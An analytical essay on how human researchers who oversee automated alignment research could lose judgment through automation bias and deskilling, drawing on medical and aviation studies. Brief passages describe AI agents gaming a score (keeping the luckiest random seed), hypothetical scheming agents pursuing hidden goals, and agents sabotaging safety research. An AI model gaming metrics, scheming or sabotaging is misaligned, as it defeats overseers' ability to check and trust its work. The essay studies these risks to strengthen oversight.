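# Erosion of Researcher Judgment through Reliance on AI Research Assistants

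## What plans to automate alignment research ask of human researchers

Under several leading proposals for making advanced AI safe, human researchers would work with capable AI systems and check their output. Checking takes skill and independent judgment, and researchers who rely on these systems every day may gradually lose both. If they didn't notice the loss, they could approve unsafe systems while believing they had examined them carefully.

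Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. Alignment researchers look for training methods that produce such systems and for tests that show when training has failed. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith simplifies the problem to a comparison between a developer's capability frontier and its safety range. The capability frontier is the most powerful system the developer has built, and the safety range is the level of capability it knows how to make safe. Alignment goes well, roughly, if the frontier stays within the safety range up to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

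AI already helps to advance AI capabilities. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Safety research done by people without AI might not keep up. This is the main motive for automated alignment research, in which AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) do a growing share of the research meant to make later AI systems safe. Repeating this process, with each generation of AI helping to align the next, more capable one while people check its work, is called bootstrapping.

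### From a minimal assistant to a chain of agents

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, set out an influential early version of the plan in *Alignment MVP* (Leike, 2022). He reasoned that humans might not be able to find a complete solution to alignment without help, but that they could aim for something smaller. He borrowed the term "minimal viable product" (MVP) to describe an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable ones. The system would not need to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many things in parallel.

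People would not need to supply the new ideas either. Leike's premise was that evaluation is often easier than generation. He found it much easier to tell whether an alignment idea was promising than to come up with a good one, and he asked what the best of a hundred, or of a million, machine-written ideas would look like. Somebody still has to pick out the best one, so the proposal depends on people being able to recognise good alignment work, possibly with help from AI they trust. An early commenter on the forum version of his post, *A minimal viable product for alignment*, argued that the main problem with the approach is that it selects for ideas that look promising to a human reviewer. Leike had a partial answer, which was that if people cannot evaluate alignment proposals, they will also fail to adopt the good ones that humans write. That seems right, but it treats people's ability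 to recognise good work as fixed, and the worry about erosion is that carrying out the plan would reduce that ability.

In 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever to pursue this idea. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes the team's plan to build a trustworthy, human-level AI alignment researcher and then use it to solve the rest of the problem, all within four years.

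*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) defines the target more exactly as an "alignment MVP", meaning AI labour that safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. Carlsmith compares building such a system first with a humans-only path, on which people work out unaided how to build an aligned superintelligence. Anyone who could do that unaided could also build an alignment MVP, which is no harder, but people might be able to build the MVP and still need its help to go further. Carlsmith thinks the attempt has a real chance of succeeding, largely because much of the research can be checked by experiment.

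He also distinguishes reaching an alignment MVP from "hand-off", the point at which humans no longer play a meaningful part in ensuring the safety or quality of the research. Before hand-off, people might let a fully automated research process run, evaluate the work as it appears, and step in only when they spot a problem. They could examine the output, as a physicist might check a textbook for mistakes, or the process behind it, as a reader does when trusting a textbook because of its authors' reputation. Researchers usually have decent evidence that their human colleagues are trying to do good work. That evidence may be harder to get for AI systems, and researchers would then rely more on evaluating the output well.

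The fullest account of the loop comes from researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, number the successive systems. Many copies of Agent N, together with human researchers, study how to align Agent N+1. Their work ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate, drawn from all the research, of how likely the next system is to be safe. More exactly, it is an estimate of

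P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence),

where a scheming agent is one that covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then joins the workforce that assesses Agent N+2. The plan assumes that Agent 0 is not scheming, and it relies on small gaps in capability between one agent and the next.

The risk of error accumulates along a chain of this kind. If, for illustration, each step carried an independent 2 per cent chance of wrongly clearing a scheming agent, the chance of at least one such mistake over ten steps would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. If the reviewers' skill declined along the way, mistakes would become more likely as the agents became more powerful. Bowkis and colleagues add that if Agent N+1 is going to do alignment research, its assessment must also include an estimate of whether anyone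 will be able to judge that research well enough to assess the agent after it.

### The judgments that stay with people

Early on, agents run fairly open-ended experiments, build test environments and monitor other models' outputs for misbehaviour. People choose the targets and judge whether a result would hold outside the experiment that produced it, whether a rising score means a better-aligned model or only a gamed metric, whether the experiments cover enough of the situations that matter, and whether the overall evidence is good enough to go ahead.

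Two of those judgments came up in an experiment at Anthropic. Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had nine Claude agents work on training a strong model using only supervision from a weaker one. A score of 0 meant that the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant that it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning known methods and reached 0.23, while the agents reached 0.97 in five days. The agents also raised their scores in ways that didn't solve the problem, such as keeping whichever random starting point happened to do best, and none of the researchers had predicted these tricks. When the researchers tried one of the agents' top ideas in Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, which is within the noise. The researchers caught both problems, and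 concluded that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and executing ideas to designing evaluations.

Other researchers divide the work similarly. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) suggest that humans choose or build the benchmarks for a given fault, agents search at scale for methods that do well on them, and humans refine what the agents find. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) expects that agents will first take over running experiments. He classes choosing metrics as conceptual research, which is harder to automate because it offers few verifiable signs of progress.

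The usual terms for this divide are crisp and fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result, has clear success criteria that experts agree on. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a paper's findings imply, lacks such criteria. People can do some fuzzy tasks well, like recognising a bus in a photograph, without being able to specify how. But human judgment is systematically flawed on hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which include weighing a body of evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest Agent N+1 is safe. Treated as independent evidence, the papers are very reassuring, but if all ten rest on the same mistaken theory of how agents behave, they may provide little more evidence than one paper.

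Even experienced people find such calls difficult. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had AI safety researchers compare research proposals and discuss their disagreements, then kept only the pairs on which they felt strongly confident. It estimates that a human researcher would agree with the chosen answer on 77 per cent of the 92 remaining pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The model Claude Fable 5 agreed on 60 per cent. Human researchers are therefore better than the model at this task for now, but their own agreement rate is modest and their lead is small.

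Researchers cannot cleanly delegate the well-defined work to AI and keep the work that requires judgment. Attacking a model to expose its faults seems like a well-defined job, but researchers who delegate it to an agent also delegate the decisions about which behaviours to look for, how to set up the test, how to interpret an ambiguous response and what to report.

Later, agents invent the metrics and the lines of research, and increasingly write the safety assessments, perhaps using concepts unfamiliar to people. Bowkis and colleagues compare the human role to a funding body evaluating the results of a grant. People read AI-written research, steer its general direction and allocate resources. They also have to decide when to hand over primary responsibility, which in this version of the plan happens once agents outperform humans at every relevant task. Because this threshold is comparative,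 agents can cross it either by improving or because humans have got worse.

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) reported that Claude was writing almost all research code at Anthropic, where people had written most of it by hand a year before. Claude was also doing most of the reading of transcripts of model behaviour, and he reported that decisions requiring research taste took up only a very small fraction of the time. Leike expects people to be able to read and understand what a human-level automated researcher is doing, since "it's our domain of expertise after all". But people plausibly gained a good part of that expertise by writing code and reading transcripts themselves.

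### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described this problem in chemical plants, power stations and cockpits four decades earlier. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she wrote that designers who regard the human operator as unreliable automate whatever they can. The operator is left with the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, and must also watch the machine and take over when it fails.

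Taking over from an automated system requires skills that operators don't use while they only monitor it. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. After a long period of monitoring, an experienced operator may have become a novice again. Operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than running the process under normal conditions.

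Bainbridge's points about thinking apply to research more directly than her points about manual control. People retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and they learn how a process behaves only through use and feedback, which classroom teaching without practice does not replace. She reports a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Operators are also asked to check the work of a machine that was installed because it does the job better than they do. Where human judgment was inadequate to begin with, she calls the monitor's task impossible. Her final irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training people.

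Carlsmith describes people who watch automated research and intervene only when they find a problem, which is close to the job Bainbridge describes. But a researcher reviewing a safety assessment has days to work, while a plant operator may have only seconds, and Bainbridge herself says that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. Her paper is also a short argument that draws on scattered studies, and it does not measure how quickly diagnostic skill fades. Still, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review published three decades later, found that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable.

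A more serious objection is that automation might give researchers more practice at the work that most needs their judgment. Wen and colleagues argue that each hour spent on a well-specified problem is taken from vaguer, riskier questions where human judgment is most needed, so automating the well-specified problems would free people for those questions. This could make researchers better at their remaining work if judgment is a separate skill that can be maintained just by exercising it. But if judgment comes from routine contact with experiments, from having seen many results fail and knowing why, automating that routine work removes its source. Bainbridge's remarks on use and feedback favour the second view, but she was writing about plant operators, and whether it holds for researchers is an empirical question.

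### Four ways the checking could fail

"Erosion of judgment" covers several processes, and they would damage the plan at different points.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation, or the absence of an alert, over contrary evidence. It can occur without any loss of skill, so it could spoil even the first safety assessment, and better training for reviewers would not necessarily prevent it. A researcher who could find the flaw in an agent's experiment may not look for it because the last forty experiments were sound, or may notice an odd result and let it pass because the monitoring system raised no alarm. Such a researcher lacks calibrated trust, which is trust that matches how often the AI is right on the kind of question at hand. An agent might deserve near-total confidence about code and far less about what the results mean. *Preparing for Automated Alignment*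 warns that the handover of research might seem fine at first and that people could easily grow complacent. Its author once proposed giving safety researchers faulty AI outputs in a blind test to see whether they caught the flaws, though he now thinks the design mostly does not work in its original form.

Deskilling, the loss of a skill because a machine now does the work, is slower. It shows in unassisted performance, which is how well a person does the task without the AI. Its effect on the plan would build up along the chain of agents, so the people assessing Agent 5 would be less able than they were when they assessed Agent 1. It would also weaken the fallback, because researchers who came to suspect an agent of sabotaging its work would have to redo the crucial parts themselves with weakened skills, as in Bainbridge's takeover problem.

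People who enter the field after the agents arrive may never acquire some research skills, because a machine does the work that would have taught them. This is called never-skilling. It would be less of a problem if the whole chain were completed in the four years that OpenAI's team once allowed, since people trained beforehand could do most of the judging. Over a longer period, or in a field that grows quickly by hiring beginners, a growing share of reviewers would never have done the kind of research they review.

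Cognitive offloading, which means using a tool to do thinking that one would otherwise do oneself, underlies both deskilling and never-skilling. It is often harmless. A researcher who uses a calculator for arithmetic loses little that alignment research needs. Offloading does harm when the thinking handed over was also the practice that maintained a judgment the researcher needs.

People can also misjudge their own understanding. A reviewer who knows she cannot follow an argument can still protect the plan by asking for more time or refusing to sign. Carlsmith calls this condition "cluelessness", meaning that the evaluator cannot tell what to think of an AI's output, and lists it among the ways evaluation can fail. But an AI's fluent explanation may make a reviewer feel she understands an argument she could not reconstruct or criticise on her own, and so lead her to approve work she would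 otherwise have sent back. The decision to hand over is especially vulnerable to this mistake because it depends on people's own estimate of how much their checking still adds.

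## Following wrong advice from a system that is usually right

Most experimental evidence on automation bias comes from medicine, where doctors have long worked with computer advice and experimenters can learn the right answer from a biopsy or years of follow-up.

A doctor makes an error of commission by following wrong advice, and an error of omission by failing to act because the machine gave no prompt.

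The idea of automation bias came from aviation research. In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey traced the problem to attention, since an operator with several jobs looks less often at the one a machine seems to be handling. They concluded that both experts and novices are prone to it, and that instructions to be careful do not prevent it. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, reviewed the evidence with a focus on health care. Most of the research they found showed that people performed better overall with computer advice, but often failed to recognise the new errors it could introduce.

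*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, an article that discusses how doctors use AI advice, lists heavy workload, complex tasks, time pressure and trust in the system as factors that make automation bias more likely. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, also found the bias in people who had only one task, typically a diagnosis, when the advice was hard to verify. Few of the studies they reviewed tested the effect against a control condition, which weakens the finding. It is still relevant to a researcher reading a safety assessment, who has one task and advice that is very hard to verify.

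The problem is difficult partly because trusting a reliable system is often reasonable. Suppose a reviewer working alone answers 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, an AI answers 95 per cent correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 100 questions, they will disagree on about 23. The AI will be right on 19 of those (100 × 0.95 × 0.20) and the reviewer on 4 (100 × 0.80 × 0.05). A reviewer who always defers to the AI will be right more often than one who never does, but will catch none of the AI's errors. Always deferring would be sensible for someone who only wanted to be right as often as possible, but it defeats the purpose of having a reviewer.

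Automation bias in the strict sense goes further than this, because people defer to the machine even when the evidence they have is enough to show that it is wrong. Experiments cannot always separate the two. Both get worse as the machine improves, because a long run of correct answers gives people more reason to trust it and fewer chances to practise doubting it.

### When the machine points to the wrong answer

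For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Beside each image was a suggested grade that the radiologists believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen it themselves. The suggested grades were correct for the first ten images, which gave the supposed system a good record, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

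Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3 and 24.8 per cent for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3 and 45.5 per cent for very experienced ones. Experience helped a good deal, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

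These figures compare radiologists' accuracy when the AI's advice was right with their accuracy when it was wrong, and right advice presumably raised the higher figure. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, reported that the researchers acknowledged they had no comparison with radiologists working unaided. If, hypothetically, inexperienced radiologists would have graded 60 per cent of the images correctly on their own, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 40 percentage points, not 60.

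The error rate was also artificial. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is far more than a system in clinical use would make, and that the answers had no consequences. He concludes that the experiment shows radiologists are susceptible but doesn't estimate how large the effect is in ordinary screening. It isn't clear which way the artificial rate biases the result, since radiologists may be more likely to grow suspicious when they see a wrong suggestion every few images than when they see one in a thousand.

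A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), does include an unaided baseline. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (weak, bulging spots in an artery), once with AI markings and once without. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers gave 19 of 30 ratings as unremarkable without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

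With 30 ratings in each group, this is weak evidence that experts are immune, and the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment clearly were not. The results may differ because a false aneurysm marking points to a particular spot, which an expert can inspect and dismiss, while a BI-RADS grade applies to the whole image, so checking it means grading the image again.

Other studies find much smaller effects, at least on one measure. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*, a review of AI tools for planning cancer treatment, cites a study in which clinicians gave up their own correct decision for a computer's wrong one in 6 per cent of cases. That figure counts only people who had already reached the right answer. It misses those who never reach it because they saw the wrong advice first, a harm the mammography experiment could detect.

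Sánchez describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues (2021) in which doctors received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice impaired their diagnoses to a similar extent whichever label it carried. So some of what researchers call automation bias is the ordinary way people take advice when they are uncertain, and a research group that checks its work by asking a senior colleague already runs the same risk. AI differs mainly in scale. A senior colleague advises a few people on a few questions, while one model may advise every reviewer in a laboratory on every question, and if it consistently gets something wrong, they will all receive the same wrong advice.

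People's confidence is a poor guide to whether the advice they are following is wrong. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), clinicians using a decision aid for autism reached the correct diagnosis 62.5 per cent of the time when the aid was right and 40 per cent when it was wrong. They were somewhat more confident with the aid than without it, though the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.058). Their confidence did not vary with whether the aid was correct. A reviewer in that position would not be able to use her confidence to decide which cases to recheck.

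### When the machine stays silent

Errors of omission are harder to study, because the experimenter needs cases that a real system has missed. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) included such cases. Ten readers from the UK breast-screening service, with a median of 14 years' experience, each read 60 mammogram cases without AI while cameras tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same cases again with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious regions. The researchers had deliberately over-represented the system's failures, with 14 cases in which it missed the cancer and another 14 in which it raised a false alarm.

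On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 71 per cent in the unaided round and 39 per cent with the AI. A typical reader went from finding about 10 of the 14 to finding 5 or 6. The unaided readers had been a good safeguard against the AI's misses, but seeing its output removed nearly half of that protection.

Eye-tracking data showed that on the missed cancers, readers fixed their gaze 0.44 times a second with the AI and 0.47 times without it. This difference of about 6 per cent seems too small to explain so large a fall in detection. Some readers may have looked at the cancer, seen no marking on it, and decided it was nothing.

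Surprisingly, on healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, the readers' specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) rose from 21 to 39 per cent when they used the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers wrongly marked something as suspicious when working alone. Only two did so with the AI, which displayed three false markings on that image. The researchers suggest that readers may find it easier to dismiss a false alarm than to compensate when the AI fails to mark a cancer, and they advise vendors to tune their systems to miss fewer cancers. They also warn against simply adding more markings, since cases with four or more took a median of 34 seconds to read, compared with 25 seconds for cases with none.

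The same two results could also have a less dramatic explanation. Every reader worked unaided first and with the AI second. If they had become generally more reluctant to call a case suspicious by the second round, they would have missed more cancers and also cleared more healthy cases, which is what happened. Having half of the readers start with the AI would have helped distinguish between these explanations. The researchers call the experiment a pilot study and advise interpreting its results with care.

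AI support for mammography has done well in routine use. Sánchez reviews MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their scans read with AI support or by the standard method of two radiologists. Reading with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, and the standard method found 5.0. Sensitivity was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without it, specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups, and AI reduced the reading workload by 44 per cent. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* describes a separate eye-tracking study in which AI made radiologists more accurate and helped them focus more on suspicious areas.

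These findings are compatible with the pilot study, in which the researchers chose cases so that the AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers. When a system flags many cancers and misses few, readers can do worse on the ones it misses and still do better on average. A trial that reports only the average would not show whether readers had become worse at catching the system's mistakes.

### When the advice is an argument

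Marking a spot on an image is very different from writing a research conclusion. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, give advice in fluent prose with reasons, which is closer to what an alignment researcher would receive from an agent.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested whether training protects doctors from such bad advice. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors saw the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

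Three other doctors scored the reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in. Doctors given unaltered advice averaged 84.9 per cent and those given advice with added errors averaged 73.3 per cent, an adjusted difference of 14 points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5 per cent of cases and the second group's in 76.1 per cent. The second group's advice contained the errors in only half of the cases, so the loss on those cases was probably larger than these averages suggest. Using the AI was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 per cent of the participants in both groups chose to use it.

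All of the doctors had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether it helped. Untrained doctors might have done much worse. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether the altered advice made doctors perform worse than they would have alone. Other research provides some evidence that wrong advice can do this. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice made an accurate decision far more likely and incorrect advice reduced accuracy significantly below the unaided baseline.

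The trial does show that doctors were still far from immune to wrong advice after 20 hours of instruction, some of it on this danger. An AI laboratory could not assume that a course on automation bias had solved the problem among its safety reviewers.

Sánchez suggests why prose might be worse than markings. A radiologist can easily check a marked region by looking at it, but checking a finished diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one independently. He presents this as a hypothesis that nobody has tested directly. If he is right, Leike's premise that evaluation is often easier than generation would hold for some kinds of AI output and fail for others. A proposed training method that anyone can run and measure would be easy to check, like the marked region, but checking a written argument that the measurements show a model to be safe would take much the same reasoning as making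 the argument.

### When people waste good advice

Reviewers can also reject advice they should have taken. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). All the doctors could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Blinded graders scored each answer on the doctor's proposed diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps.

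The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent, and those without it 74 per cent. The adjusted difference was 2 points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8, which is consistent with a modest benefit but not a large one. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent, using a prompt that the researchers had written and refined. The doctors therefore had access to a source that was much better than they were at this task, but their scores were barely higher with it.

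Goh and colleagues did not measure why the model's advantage disappeared. Doctors may have seen correct suggestions and dismissed them because they clashed with a first impression, but other explanations fit equally well. The doctors had no training in how to prompt the model, and 14 of the 50 had used such a tool once or never. Some may have asked narrow questions and received mediocre answers, in which case they had no good advice to reject. The model's score of 92 per cent also came from tidy case summaries that clinicians had prepared, and Goh and colleagues caution against taking it as a reason to let the model diagnose patients unsupervised.

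There is independent evidence that people do reject good advice from machines. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, describes algorithm aversion, the tendency of people to override a program's advice even after learning that it is more accurate than they are. About three-quarters of the studies on the subject find it, and it is strongest among highly trained experts, including doctors. The experienced radiologists who resisted wrong suggestions may therefore have been discounting all advice from machines, in which case they would reject good suggestions too.

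Later trials have found better results for doctors working with a model. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 doctors made treatment decisions on five cases whose details emerged step by step. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) describes the result as a modest improvement for those with GPT-4. The copilot study, which tested a voice system that made suggestions during simulated consultations, adds that benefits may be larger when doctors have had training or when the AI is built into their workflow. It also found a sign of over-reliance. Together, the trials suggest that the null result of 2023 was partly due to users' inexperience with the tool and the tool's awkward design.

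### When a person and an AI do better together

In medicine, a person and an AI working together ideally do better than either would alone, but they usually haven't. Medical Economics reports a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of doctors and AI did no better than the AI alone or whichever of the two was stronger.

A little algebra shows how demanding the condition is. Let e be the share of questions that the AI gets wrong. Let c be the chance that the reviewer catches and corrects a wrong answer, and d the chance that the reviewer replaces a right answer with a wrong one. The team's error rate is then

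e(1 − c) + (1 − e)d.

This is lower than e, the AI's own error rate, only if ec > (1 − e)d, or equivalently

c / d > (1 − e) / e.

When an AI is wrong 5 per cent of the time, a reviewer has to be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one for their changes to improve the results on average. When it is wrong 1 per cent of the time, they have to be more than 99 times as likely. So as the AI improves, reviewers have to get better at telling good output from bad to avoid making the results worse.

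People do have some of this ability. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), participants chose between manoeuvres with the help of an automated aid. They followed its advice on 75.3 per cent of the trials when it was right and on 56.6 per cent when it was wrong, so they were not following it blindly. An earlier experiment in the same work showed a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant. If participants who rejected wrong advice always took the better option instead, then c was about 43 per cent and d about 25 per cent, a ratio of less than 2. At those rates, people would improve on an aid only if it was wrong more than about 36 per cent of the time.

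For a team to succeed, the person must be able to solve some of the problems that the AI gets wrong and recognise which ones those are. Without AI, the breast-screening readers found most of the cancers it had missed, but they did not reliably recognise its errors once they could see its markings. This suggests that the loss depends partly on when and how people see the AI's answer, which a laboratory can change.

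The inequality gives all mistakes equal weight, but in alignment research some would do more harm than others. A reviewer who rejects a sound analysis adds some days of repeated work, while one who accepts a flawed analysis might help clear a scheming agent for deployment. A laboratory could sensibly keep reviewers whose false alarms slow the research and even make it slightly worse on average, provided they catch the serious errors.

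### Counting the errors that get through

A simpler sum shows how weaker checking affects the number of mistakes that survive review. If AI agents produce N analyses, a share e of them contain an error, and reviewers catch a share c of those errors, then

undetected errors = N × e × (1 − c).

The following example uses invented numbers for 200 analyses. However, its catch rates of 45 and 25 per cent are close to how often the very experienced and the moderately experienced radiologists graded an image correctly despite wrong advice.

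| AI error rate | Catch rate | Flawed analyses | Caught | Undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 5% | 45% | 10 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 1% | 25% | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1% | 0% | 2 | 0 | 2 |

If the AI stays the same and the reviewers become less careful, undetected errors rise from 2 to 5.5. But if the AI's error rate falls to 1 per cent over the same period, only 1.5 errors go undetected, even though the reviewers now catch just a quarter of them. Even if they caught none, they would miss no more errors than careful reviewers did before. Research can therefore become more reliable while checking gets much worse, so showing that reviewers' catch rate will fall is not enough to show that automation bias will harm alignment research.

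A laboratory cannot easily tell which row of the table it is in, because reviewers don't see the errors they miss. Between the first two rows, the number of errors caught per 200 analyses falls from 8 to 4.5. A laboratory that assumed its reviewers were still catching 80 per cent would conclude that the AI was now making only 5.6 errors per 200 analyses and that reviewers were missing about one of them. They would actually be missing 5.5. The laboratory would mistake its reviewers' complacency for an improvement in the AI and see reason to check even less.

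A count of errors also doesn't show how serious they are or how hard they are to catch. One misjudged assumption in an overall safety assessment may do more harm than two undetected coding slips in minor experiments. Reviewers are also likely to catch more of the coding slips, because some of them crash the program, while a bad assumption about how agents behave gives no such signal. As the AI improves, the errors that are easy to find may well disappear first, and the remaining errors would then be harder to catch on average than before.

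Errors can also occur together. An error rate of 1 per cent could mean that about two analyses in every batch of 200 have unrelated faults, which other analyses would tend to expose. It could also mean that in one batch out of a hundred, all 200 analyses share the same fault. In the second case, the laboratory would usually see no errors, and the analyses in the bad batch would agree with one another because they were all wrong in the same way.

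## What happens to experts' skills when a machine does the work

Researchers can observe automation bias while people are using the machine, but to detect deskilling they have to test how well people work without it, and few employers have a reason to allow that. Aviation is an exception because airline crews have used autopilots and navigation computers for decades, regulators want to know whether crews could cope without them, and researchers can turn the automation off in a simulator without endangering anyone.

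### Pilots flying without automation

In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, then tested them after four months without any flying. The pilots' "hand-eye" skills, such as scanning the dials and moving the controls, were largely intact. Their cognitive skills, such as recalling procedures, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal readings, had deteriorated significantly.

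Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, asked whether the same split would appear in pilots who fly regularly but leave much of the work to computers. They put 16 airline pilots, with an average of nearly 18,000 flight hours, in a Boeing 747 simulator. A copilot who knew about the experiment carried out routine requests but gave no advice and pointed out no problems.

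Casner and colleagues judged the pilots' hand-flying skills somewhat rusty but largely intact. The pilots flew parts of the route on autopilot, parts by hand with a display that showed them which way to steer, and parts by hand using only the basic instruments. Only 2 of the 16 practised flying on basic instruments even sometimes, yet the group went off course on just 1 of 48 assignments when flying the arrival that way. They missed more of their assigned speeds by hand than on autopilot, though the difference during the arrival was not statistically significant. They did worst when they had to break off a landing and climb away, a busy phase in which they missed 12 of 32 speeds in one of the two hand-flown conditions.

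The pilots had much more trouble finding their way. The researchers took away the flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and steers it from one point on the route to the next, and asked them to navigate by radio beacon. All 16 had trained thoroughly in this method, but none still practised it. Nearly all could tune in a beacon and fly to it, but four never set the final approach course printed on their chart and ended up at least two nautical miles to one side of it. Three descended below the published minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after breaking off the landing. Only one pilot completed the sequence without an error of this kind. The others still knew how to work the equipment, but they had failed to keep checking the chart, work out where they were and decide what had to happen next.

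The researchers also secretly disabled the system that normally warns of instrument failures, then made instruments fail. When the altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but only 11 checked the other altimeters, which were working. Twelve strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, including all five who had not checked. When every airspeed reading failed at once, 15 of the 16 followed the false readings until the stall warning went off, and eight set it off at least four times. The pilots were good at noticing problems but much worse at investigating them. Those who had practised puzzling failures in their airline's refresher training did no better, possibly because such training covers only a few familiar faults.

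About every two minutes during normal flight, a researcher asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight or something else. Their thoughts had wandered 20 per cent of the time on full automation and 7 per cent when they flew by hand on basic instruments. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (r = 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (r = 0.76), but their hand flying was no worse. Casner and colleagues think that some pilots stop following the flight once the computer is navigating, and so lose practice at following it. One stated purpose of the automation was to give pilots more time to follow the flight. Wen and colleagues hope that automation will free alignment researchers in a similar way, but judging by these pilots, people do not always use the freed attention as intended.

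The experiment cannot confirm this explanation. Daydreaming alone may make pilots navigate badly, even if they have lost no skill. The researchers also tested each pilot only once, so they could not show that the pilots had ever done better. They inferred a decline from the training the pilots had received.

### Recent practice and long experience

Recent practice seems to protect a skill better than long experience. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand on basic instruments. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month and use automation heavily, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy significantly better than total flying hours or time since flight school.

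This result fits with the 747 experiment because the two studies measured errors differently. Casner and colleagues counted an error only when a pilot strayed by more than 10 knots or 300 feet, or when the needle showing the course swung all the way to one side. Haslbeck and Hoermann scored the average deviation from the ideal path. A pilot can fly less precisely than before and still stay within the limits Casner and colleagues used.

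For his doctoral thesis, *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, Ebbatson (2009) had pilots fly a demanding task by hand, and an examiner judged that a significant proportion flew it poorly. Here too, how well they flew depended on how much hand flying they had done recently, not on how much they had done over the longer term.

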